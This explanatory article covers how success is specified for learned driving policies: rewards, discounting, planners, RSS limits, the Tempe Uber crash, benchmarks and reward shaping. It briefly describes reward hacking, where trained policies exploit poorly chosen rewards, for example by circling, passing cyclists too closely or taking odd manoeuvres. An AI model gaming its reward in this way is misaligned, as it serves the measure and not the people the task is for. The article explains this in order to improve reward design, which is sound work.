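# Specifying success for self-driving cars that learn: rewards, metrics and fatal crashes

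## What a learned driving policy is and where its goal comes from

A learned driving policy is a computer program, usually a neural network, that has been trained to turn what a car observes into steering and acceleration. Engineers choose a numerical measure of success and let a training procedure adjust the program until it scores well, instead of writing out a response to each situation as they would for a rule-based controller. The usual method is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error without being told which actions to take. The *Introduction* chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook defines it as learning how to map situations to actions so as to maximise a numerical reward. The car's builders therefore shape its behaviour largely through the measure they pick, and two similar measures can favour very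 different driving.

Suppose a measure of success for a 10 km trip across a city gives a car one point per kilometre and subtracts 2 points for a collision. A car that drives well for 5 km and then hits another vehicle gets 3 points, while a car that never leaves its parking space gets 0, so the crash ranks higher. With a collision penalty of 100, the car that crashed gets −95 and the parked car ranks higher. These numbers are invented, but the pair of drives comes from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), which uses it to check reward functions. The paper presumes that any appropriate set of stakeholders would rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain collision, and only the larger penalty matches that preference.

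### From a drive to a number

Reinforcement learning divides a drive into short time steps, often a tenth of a second each. The state is the situation at a given step. In *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026), it consists of each vehicle's position, velocity and heading. The action is what the policy does next, typically an acceleration and a steering angle. The designer chooses this level of detail, and Sutton and Barto note in an exercise in their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that driving actions could equally be defined as tyre torques, muscle twitches or decisions about where to go.

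Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) train driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. At each step, their network receives the positions and speeds of the 63 closest objects, the 200 closest pieces of road, the state of any traffic lights and the next points on its route. It then picks one of seven accelerations, from −4 m/s² (hard braking) to +4 m/s², and one of thirteen steering angles.

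The remaining terms build on these:

- A policy, written π, maps each state to a probability for each possible action. A real car never has the full state, only its own observations, so in practice the policy works from those.
- A trajectory, written τ, is the record of one drive: state, action, next state, next action, and so on to the end.
- The reward R is a number that the policy receives after each step. It depends on the state, the action and the state that followed.
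- The return G is the sum of the rewards along one trajectory: G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … up to the last step.
- The expected return J is the average of G over all the drives that a policy might produce, from all the starting situations it might meet: J(π) = E[G(τ)].

Nobody can observe J directly. Developers estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the returns.

A real reward function can be very short. The one in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) gives +1 for coming within 2 metres of the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 for everything else. Every reward function outputs a single number. This relies on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the assumption that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal.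 For driving, that means putting arrival times, injuries and uncomfortable braking on one scale.

Because J averages over many drives, it also determines how much crash risk is worth taking. Suppose two policies face the 10 km trip many times. Policy A takes every trip, finishes 99 out of 100 and crashes halfway through the other one. Policy B stays parked on 5 trips in 100, for example in thick fog, and finishes the other 95 without a collision. With the penalty of 2, policy A has an expected return of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (5 − 2) = 9.93, against 9.5 for policy B. With the penalty of 100, policy A drops to 8.95 and policy B stays at 9.5. Policy B ranks higher whenever the penalty is above 45. Knox and colleagues point out that different definitions of J typically produce different rankings of policies and different best policies, so even with a perfect training algorithm, the quality of the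 resulting policy depends on the J it maximises.

### How training raises the return

The network starts with random weights, so its first actions are close to random. It drives many simulated trips while the computer records every state, action and reward. A second network, called the critic, learns from these records to predict the return that usually follows from a given state. Training then compares the actual return with the critic's prediction. Suppose the critic predicts 6 points for a car stuck behind a lorry, the policy changes lane, and the drive goes on to earn 8. Training adjusts the weights to make a lane change slightly more probable in similar states. If the drive had earned only 4, training would have made a lane change slightly less probable. The updated policy then drives a new batch of trips, and the cycle repeats, often for billions of steps. Many driving projects use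 an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the policy.

The critic matters because much of the reward for a drive comes only at the end, when the car reaches its destination or fails to. A reward that comes minutes late gives little indication of which of several thousand actions led to it. Designers are often tempted to add rewards for behaviour they think will help. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against this, because a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them and still lose the game.

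In this procedure, only the rewards represent what the designers want. If an odd manoeuvre earns more reward than good driving, training makes the network more likely to choose it, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

All of this happens in simulators because learning to drive by trial and error takes far more experience than anyone could safely collect on real roads, as Sisask and colleagues note. A network with random weights would also crash almost immediately. Photorealistic simulators such as CARLA, an open-source program that many research groups share, model the world in detail but run relatively slowly. Faster simulators drop the camera images and represent traffic as boxes moving along lanes. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues built one such simulator, Gigaflow, for *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). It produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on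 one eight-processor machine.

### Discounting the future

Most training multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, and then adds up the results: G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. Only the next reward counts when γ is 0, while distant rewards keep most of their weight when γ is close to 1.

How much a given γ discounts a delayed reward depends on the length of the step. Cornelisse and colleagues use 0.99 with steps of 0.1 seconds, which halves a reward's weight for about every 7 seconds of delay. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues use an only slightly higher value, 0.999, with steps of 0.3 seconds, which halves the weight about every three and a half minutes.

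The two discounts can lead to quite different behavior at a red light. Suppose a destination worth 1 point lies just beyond a light that will stay red for 20 seconds. Under the 7-second halving, waiting reduces the value of that point to about 0.13, so running the light gives a higher return unless the penalty exceeds 0.87. Under the slower discount, a penalty of 0.07 is enough to make waiting the better choice. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues address this partly by capping simulated red lights at 10 seconds during training, so that a policy with a substantial red-light penalty never gains by running one.

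*MILER* (2026), which describes a method for moving policies from simulation to real vehicles, sets the discount factor γ to 1 to prevent hasty driving. Delay alone then doesn't reduce the value of a reward. But this also gives the policy little incentive to take any risk, and it could learn to stand still. Partly to prevent that, *MILER* starts training with milder penalties for collisions and rough driving.

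Whether discounting belongs in the goal is debatable. Knox and colleagues report that for tasks with a natural end, such as a drive, the undiscounted sum is generally considered the correct statement of the problem, and that researchers discount anyway because it helps the algorithms learn. On that view, a driving policy trained with discounting is optimized for the wrong goal, and the red-light calculation suggests that the difference between the two goals is not always small.

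### Self-play and imitation learning

A simulated car needs other road users around it. In self-play, copies of the same policy control all of them. As the policy improves, so does the traffic, and the task gets harder at about the pace the learner can handle. In Gigaflow, a single network drives up to 150 road users at once, from pedestrians to lorries. Each has its own randomly drawn reward weights, which the others cannot observe, so some drive cautiously and a few run lights. Self-play became known through games like chess, where +1 for a win is a sufficient goal because one player's gain is the other's loss. Driving, however, requires strangers to coordinate, and copies of one policy can settle on conventions that work perfectly among themselves but that no human shares. Cornelisse and colleagues mention that a reward for safe arrival alone does not rule out driving in reverse or on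 the wrong side of the road. *SPACeR* (2025) treats this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to putting such policies on real roads.

Imitation learning needs no reward function. Developers split recordings of human driving into pairs of what the driver faced and what the driver did, then adjust the network to raise the probability it assigns to the recorded action. The objective is to match the recordings, so the policy picks up the recorded drivers' habits and standard of care. Problems arise when a small error by the policy puts the car in a situation the recordings do not cover. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives the example of a car that has drifted close to the edge of the road. Expert drivers rarely get into that position, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from it, whereas a policy trained in self-play encounters it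 often.

### Where else a notion of success enters

A policy's goal comes mainly from its training objective, whether expected return or closeness to human driving, but the simulator also shapes it, most clearly by deciding when a drive ends. Sisask and colleagues end a simulated drive after a collision if that vehicle's collision penalty is high enough, reasoning that a real drive would end there too and earn nothing more. In the 10 km example with a penalty of 2, a car that crashes halfway and may carry on loses 2 points. If the crash ends the drive, the car also loses the 5 points it would have earned on the remaining road, for a total loss of 7. If the reward instead subtracts points for every second on the road, ending the drive reduces the loss from a crash, because the subtractions stop. The simulator's physics matters too. Without a limit on tyre grip, a car can take a sharp bend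 at an impossible speed and still collect its full reward, so Sisask and colleagues added a friction limit.

The metric used to test a driving policy often differs from the objective used to train it. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator and catalogues their reward formulations separately from their test metrics, which include success rate, collision rate and lane deviation.

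Even a simple reward and a simple metric can rank two policies differently. Cornelisse and colleagues train on the reward of +1, −1 and 0 described above, and their main test score is 1 for a safe arrival and 0 for anything else. Suppose one policy arrives on 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10%, while another arrives on 85% and runs out of time on the rest. If we ignore discounting, the first has the lower expected return, 0.80 against 0.85, but the higher score, 0.90 against 0.85. The rankings differ because the reward is −1 for a crash and 0 for running out of time, while the score is 0 for both.

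Training and testing sometimes define the same offence differently. During training, Sisask and colleagues penalise a car for a "red-light violation" if its outline touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA's test also penalises a car that crossed the line earlier but has not fully entered the intersection when the light turns red. A drive with no violations under the training definition can therefore have one under CARLA's.

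The acceptance criterion is the standard a policy must meet before it may drive on public roads or stay there. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. They set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. The January draft, quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, required a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver". The training procedure does not use this standard. A policy can have a high return and a high test score and still fall short of it, so someone has to argue from those scores that the policy meets the standard. The assessment continues after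 launch, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring cars on the road to see whether they meet the metrics on which the company based its approval.

A human baseline also leaves open which roads and conditions the comparison covers. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that an earlier United Nations rule, Regulation 157, uses human driving as its baseline but doesn't tie the comparison to the specific conditions in which the automated system will operate. The corresponding European Union act does. Without that link, a car that drives only on dry motorways could pass by beating an average that includes icy country lanes.

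## How written rules and learned objectives control a car differently

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the car 40 metres ahead has slowed to 15 m/s. A rule-based controller, a planner that minimises a hand-written cost and a learned policy might all brake in ways a passenger couldn't tell apart. But each computes the decision to brake differently, which affects how engineers find and correct mistakes.

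### A formula for following another car

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) calculates a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car in front and the difference between the two speeds. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to simulate motorway jams, and researchers have since used it to drive test cars in simulators. In its usual form, the acceleration is

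a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

The values below for the situation itself come from the example, and the rest are typical settings listed in *Flow* (2017), which describes a framework for traffic experiments:

- v is the car's speed (20 m/s), and v₀ is the speed it would reach on an empty road (30 m/s).
- s is the bumper-to-bumper gap (40 m), and s\* is the gap the car should have at this moment.
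- Δv is the speed at which the car is closing in on the one ahead (5 m/s).
- s₀ is the gap to keep in standing traffic (2 m), and T is the time gap to keep when moving (1 s).
- a is the maximum acceleration (1 m/s²), and b is a comfortable rate of braking (1.5 m/s²).
- δ controls how the acceleration tapers off as the car approaches v₀ (4).

The desired gap s\* is 2 + 20 + 40.8 = 62.8 m, well above the actual gap of 40 m. The acceleration is 1 − 0.20 − 2.47, or about −1.7 m/s², which is slightly harder than comfortable braking. If the car in front were still travelling at 20 m/s, s\* would be only 22 m and the car would accelerate gently at 0.5 m/s². An engineer can state the purpose of each term. For example, *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) explains that the term with Δv keeps braking within the comfortable rate in nearly all situations, and that the car brakes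 harder when the gap gets too small.

### What a learned policy has in place of the formula

A learned policy consists of its network's weights and has no explicit T or s₀. If the Tartu policy of Sisask and colleagues brakes for the slowing car, it does so because braking in similar states led to higher returns during training. Its following distance is a by-product of the collision penalty, the discount factor and the behaviour of the simulated traffic. Engineers can measure that distance by running the policy many times, but they cannot look it up in the network or edit it directly.

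### Searching for the cheapest trajectory

A cost-based planner generates many possible trajectories for the next few seconds, calculates a cost for each and follows the one with the lowest cost, instead of using a braking formula. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) builds sixteen planners from textbook methods. One of them, a lattice planner, draws smooth curves from the car's current position and speed to a range of sideways offsets and end speeds, and adds candidates for stopping and for following. It discards any curve that would hit another road user's forecast position. The cost of each remaining curve covers discomfort, speed, distance from the intended path, closeness to other road users and leaving the drivable area.

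In an example with invented penalties, the planner might consider three responses to the slowing car ahead. It discards holding 20 m/s in the same lane because that leads to a collision. Braking to 15 m/s incurs penalties of 2 for discomfort, 5 for lost speed and 1 for closeness, for a total of 8. Moving to the left lane at full speed incurs 3 for discomfort, 4 for leaving the path and 2 for closeness, a total of 9. The planner chooses braking because its total is lower. If engineers raise the weight on lost speed by half, the total for braking rises to 10.5 and the car overtakes instead.

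This planner therefore also optimises a measure of success, and a poorly chosen weight can cause the same kind of trouble as a poorly chosen reward. Look used a random search, rather than setting all the weights by hand, and chose them by their scores on a set of training scenes, such as 120 scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset. One type of planner tuned this way barely accelerated and completed little of its route when Look moved it unchanged to another simulator.

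The planner and a learned policy differ in degree, and much of the difference is in when the optimisation happens. The planner compares trajectories while the car is driving and can log the score it gave each one. A learned policy is optimised during training, and the car only runs the result.

| | Rule-based controller | Cost-based planner | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a rare event | Engineers write it in advance, or a general rule covers it | A search finds it, using costs that engineers wrote | Training produces it, from the reward and the events in the simulator or recordings |
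| Tracing a fault | Check which rule applied and what its inputs were | Compare the logged costs of the chosen trajectory and a better one | Run many variants of the situation and infer a cause |
| Repairing it | Change a rule or a parameter | Change a weight, a cost term or a forecast | Change the reward or the data, retrain and test again |
| Situations nobody foresaw | The rule still gives an output, which may not make sense | The search copes if the costs and forecasts still fit | The network responds as training on other situations happens to carry over |

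The effects of changing the IDM are easy to predict. Raising T from 1 to 1.6 seconds, the value that Treiber and colleagues use, changes the acceleration in the example from −1.7 to −2.7 m/s² and has no effect on an empty road. Retraining a learned policy to keep a longer distance could also change how it merges or turns, so engineers have to test merging and turning again.

A readable rule can still be wrong outside the cases its authors had in mind. If the car 40 metres ahead is stationary, the same IDM settings produce a braking command of about 21 m/s², roughly twice what tyres can achieve on a dry road, although 5 m/s² would be enough to stop in time. The formula also covers only a car and the vehicle in front of it in a single lane. It can respond to a pedestrian stepping into the road only if other code treats her as an obstacle. Real driving software therefore needs many more rules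 about what counts as an obstacle and where it is likely to go.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

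The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when its radar detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact and about 107 metres away. Braking at less than 2 m/s² from that point would have stopped it in time. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between that label and "other", meaning an unknown object. It then changed to "bicycle", back to "other" and finally to "bicycle" again.

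The software's forecast of her path depended on how it labeled her. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would generally travel along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was crossing, but the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the label changed. For about four seconds, its forecasts alternated between standing still and moving along the next lane, and neither put her in the car's path. Labeling her a pedestrian might not have been enough, because the software did not assume that pedestrians away from a crosswalk meant to cross. It could forecast a crossing only from their measured movement, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

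With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software finally predicted that Herzberg would be in the car's path. Avoiding her now required braking harder than 7 m/s², the most that the software allowed. Uber's engineers had written a rule that held back braking for one second in such emergencies, so that a false alarm would not cause violent braking and the human operator could take over. The operator received no alert when that second began. When it ended, a second rule applied. If the maximum permitted braking could not prevent a crash, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

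The faulty forecasts probably mattered more than the delayed braking. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the one-second delay began. The software also let braking increase by at most 5 m/s² per second. A rough calculation suggests that immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h under this limit, or to about 37 km/h under the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later. By contrast, in Uber's simulation of the crash with its September 2018 software, the car recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

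Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. It did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

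The operator was supposed to watch the road, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one the previous autumn and rarely checked the videos of its operators. Its training prepared them for jaywalkers, so the company had foreseen this kind of situation but had not built it into the software's forecasts.

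Engineers had written these rules, so investigators could connect each one to the crash and Uber could change it. The revised software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for jaywalking, no longer delayed braking, and braked hard even when that could only make an impact less severe. The changing labels were a different kind of problem, because recognising objects is difficult for any automated driving system. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have expected such errors and managed them with additional layers of protection.

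### Putting limits around a learned policy

Engineers can add written rules to a learned policy as a safeguard. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to drive from sensor data, finds that the public evidence for their safety still consists mainly of benchmark results, with few formal guarantees. It predicts that practical systems will need mechanisms that monitor or constrain the learned planner while it drives.

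A widely used basis for such limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. RSS turns five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, into mathematics. Its aim is that a car should never cause a crash, since no car can rule out being hit by others. The safe distance behind another car is

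d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The other symbols describe a bad case: the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max.

For the same two cars, with illustrative values of 0.5 s for ρ, 2 m/s² for a, 5 m/s² for b_min and 8 m/s² for b_max, the safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 14.1 = 40.3 m, so the actual gap of 40 m is slightly too short. Under RSS, the rear car has half a second to respond, during which it may accelerate at no more than 2 m/s². After that, it must brake at 5 m/s² or more until the gap is safe. If the front car stays at 15 m/s, the IDM's gentle braking restores a safe distance within that half second, so the rear car doesn't need to brake harder.

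The guarantee holds because a gap has to become unsafe before a rear-end collision can happen, and at that moment the formula leaves just enough room for the required response. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the model for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other. The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max. A very high b_max would make that assumption more likely to hold, but the car would then have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which in the example means a gap of 54 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values, because the values determine which risks a driver may reasonably take.

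*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer of this kind to an existing learned policy without retraining it. Five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. Each rule converts the current scene into a limit on braking, throttle or steering, and the layer sends the permitted command closest to the policy's proposal. Suppose the policy proposes 0.4 on a scale from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), but the red-light rule allows at most −0.3. The car receives −0.3 with the steering unchanged, and engineers can see which rule was responsible. In simulator tests, the layer raised the success rate by 15% and reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53%, while the overall driving score stayed the same.

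Such layers work only as well as the information they receive. This one uses the learned system's object detections and planned path, so an error in either can affect both the policy and the layer. To reduce this risk, it also uses radar to find solid objects that the network has no label for. In Tempe, an RSS check based on Uber's forecasts would have used the same wrong predicted path for Herzberg, whereas the Volvo's factory system had its own means of detecting her.

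The physical values are uncertain too. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that braking depends on tyre wear, brake temperature, road surface, slope and bends, and that the car cannot know all of these exactly. If the rear car in the example can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 5, the safe distance rises from 40 to 70 m. Always assuming the worst case would avoid this error, but the car would then keep the distance needed on an icy hill even on a dry road, and few people would want to use it.

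Koopman and colleagues also found that the original formula can give too short a distance, because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. A rear car with better brakes could hit the front car before either has stopped. Suppose a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² approaches a lorry at 10 m/s that brakes at only 2 m/s². Ignoring response time, the formula gives a safe distance of 31.3 m, but the car gains 33.3 m on the lorry before their speeds match. The paper adds a second calculation for such cases.

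*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes other monitors, including some that detect inputs unlike the training data and some that switch to a fallback controller if the planned path conflicts with the predicted movement of nearby road users. A car that avoids every collision may still fail to do its job. In simulated highway tests, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that conventional safety layers do not detect faulty high-level commands, which can leave a car driving safely towards a point from which it can no longer complete its trip.

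### How the approaches compare on benchmarks

Hand-written planners had a clear early lead on nuPlan, a benchmark based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), by then more than twenty years old, beat every leading learned planner in closed-loop tests, where the planner's actions determine what it meets next. The learned planners were better at predicting what the human driver had done, which most of them had been trained to do. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, also ranks the IDM first in closed-loop tests. It cautions that the simulated traffic followed a similar model, which may have given the IDM an unfair advantage.

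Learned planners have since caught up on the standard test. The scores below, out of 100, come from Look's comparison and cover tests where other traffic reacts to the car.

| Planner | Type | Standard test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's lattice planner | Hand-written cost | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 90.6 | – |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned from human driving | 82.8 | 69.2 |
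| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned, plus rules | 92.9 | 82.0 |

Small differences in nuPlan scores mean little. PDM-Closed selects among IDM trajectories using a function that closely resembles the benchmark's metric, which helps its score, while the hard test consists of scenarios chosen because PDM-Closed struggles with them. The strongest results come from combining rule-based and learned planners. *Mosaic* (2026) does this and outscores the self-play policy from Gigaflow on nuPlan. Its largest improvement over PDM-Closed, 26.8%, comes in situations outside those its component planners specialise in.

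On nuPlan, planners receive the exact positions of other road users, so Look also ran a test with imperfect perception. The test uses UniAD, a learned system that plans a path from camera images, and HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator. Look kept UniAD's perception and replaced only its planner with each of the sixteen textbook planners. Nine of them scored higher than UniAD's learned planner, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. WA-JEPA, a newer learned model, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, so the result shows a weakness in UniAD's planner more than a general advantage for hand-written planners.

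Swapping the planner also helps trace faults inside a learned system. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the test cannot separate planning errors from perception errors.

The textbook planner improved most on UniAD's planner in scenarios with stationary and oncoming cars. It hit the stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. It did no better against cars that steered towards it, because it checked for collisions using UniAD's forecasts, which did not include the turn. UniAD's planner did better in some of these scenarios only because it drove faster and had already passed when the other car arrived.

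## Writing the reward and setting the cost of a crash

Written limits such as RSS can stop a learned policy from following too closely, but within those limits the policy still drives in whatever way earned the most reward in training. To write the reward, designers list the outcomes that matter and the people they affect, find a way to measure each outcome, combine the measurements into one number, and check whether that number ranks drives the way people would.

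### From wishes to a number

Knox and colleagues list the outcomes of a drive as progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. The people affected include passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, residents, manufacturers and regulators, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each person's injury.

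In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) start from ordinary requests and ask why each one matters. Someone who wants the car to avoid roadworks probably wants a shorter trip, and someone who wants it to avoid tolls wants a cheaper one. The reward should then measure minutes and dollars. A policy rewarded for avoiding roadworks might take a long detour around a site that would have delayed it by ten seconds.

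Some outcomes, such as collisions and progress, are hard to measure. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. That would detect a crash into a wall, but a 1,500 kg car loses only about 5% of its speed when it hits a 75 kg pedestrian, so collisions with people need a separate measurement. For progress, Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. A reward proportional to distance gives both cars the same average, even though few passengers would choose to be left halfway.

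Measurements can also overlap. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both cover damage to the car, so they count it twice. Shi and Knox draw a graph of which measurements influence which others, and leave out a measurement if the reward already covers everything that directly causes it. This can conflict with the advice to measure outcomes, because the causes of a crash include driving habits such as speed and following distance.

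The usual way to combine the measurements is a weighted sum, which requires deciding, for example, how many minutes of travel time an episode of hard braking is worth. Shi and Knox propose finding the weights by asking people to compare invented drives. Suppose a passenger would accept a trip three minutes longer to avoid one episode of hard braking, but not ten minutes longer. The weight on hard braking is then between 3 and 10 times the weight on a minute, and a question about six minutes roughly halves that range. They work out the mathematics of choosing the questions but do not try them on people. Crash risk would probably be the hardest weight to find this way. The risk of a death on an ordinary trip is around 1 in 10 million, and few people are likely to have a stable opinion on whether saving a minute is worth doubling that risk.

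Designers can check the reward by ranking a few drives themselves and seeing whether it gives the same order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into a score between −1 and 1, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. When there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs of drives that the two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, with that difference divided by the total number of pairs.

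In their driving example, a safe arrival has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked disagrees with the reward on one of the six possible pairs, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Any crash penalty above 90 would raise the coefficient to 1. The coefficient counts every pair equally, so a reward that gets only the crash comparison wrong can still score well. In a study with 11 practitioners, seeing the coefficient raised by 41% the rate at which they picked a reward that trained good policies, but the task was a toy problem about finding food and water.

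*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a written record to accompany the finished reward. The record covers which metrics the designers included and why, which ones they monitor but left out of the reward, and any known cases of reward hacking in the same field.

### Reward shaping

Reward shaping means adding rewards for behaviour that should help, like the chess program's reward for taking pieces. Delavari and colleagues find many such rewards in their survey of CARLA research, including ones for keeping the car pointed along the lane, steering smoothly and completing each step without a collision.

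A bonus for keeping to the middle of the lane can teach a policy to pass cyclists too closely. Suppose the car earns 0.1 points for every tenth of a second it stays in the middle and loses 1,000 points for hitting a cyclist. Moving over for four seconds to give a cyclist more room forfeits 40 × 0.1 = 4 points. If the extra room lowers the chance of a collision from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000, it saves only 1.8 points on average, so the policy learns to stay in the middle. The bonus also rewards slow driving, because a car that takes twice as long to cover the same route collects twice as much. One of the papers that Knox and colleagues surveyed describes a milder case, in which a racing policy took poor lines partly because its reward favoured the centre of the track.

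Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. On each step from s to s′, the policy receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole drive, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + γ²[γΦ(s₄) − Φ(s₃)] + …

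The γΦ(s₂) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₂) in the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₁) and the discounted potential of the last state. If the potential is 0 wherever a drive can end, the total is −Φ(s₁), no matter what the car did. Every policy that starts from the same state gets the same extra amount, so the shaping cannot change which one is best.

For the lane example, the potential could be −0.5 times the distance in metres from the lane's centre. Without discounting, the car loses 0.5 points when it moves out by 1 m to pass a cyclist and regains them when it moves back. The detour carries no net penalty, but a policy still learning to steer receives a penalty as soon as it drifts.

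The condition on final states is easy to overlook. Suppose the potential is minus the remaining distance on a 10 km trip. A car that crashes halfway has collected 5 extra points, and it gets another 5 when the crash moves the potential from −5 to 0. This doesn't reward crashing, because a car that arrives also collects 10 extra points in total, and so does a parked car when its time runs out. Only the original reward separates the three. Without the jump to 0 at the end, the crashed car would keep 5 extra points and the parked car would get none.

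Because the extra rewards depend on a change in potential, the agent loses as much by moving away from the goal as it gains by moving towards it. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles under rewards that lacked this symmetry. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping can guarantee an unchanged best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives an intuition for why potential-based shaping is safe. For several learning algorithms, it has the same effect as changing the initial guesses about which actions lead to high returns. The practical gain may be small. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally,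 though it was less sensitive to scaling than ordinary shaping.

Whether a term counts as shaping can depend on its purpose. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a continuous penalty for risky situations, such as a short time to collision, alongside the penalty for actual crashes. If the risk penalty is there only to prevent crashes, it is shaping. But late braking frightens passengers even when no crash follows, so a near miss is partly a bad outcome in itself. A penalty for that outcome should reflect only the fright, because the crash penalty covers the crashes.

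### What a survey of published rewards found

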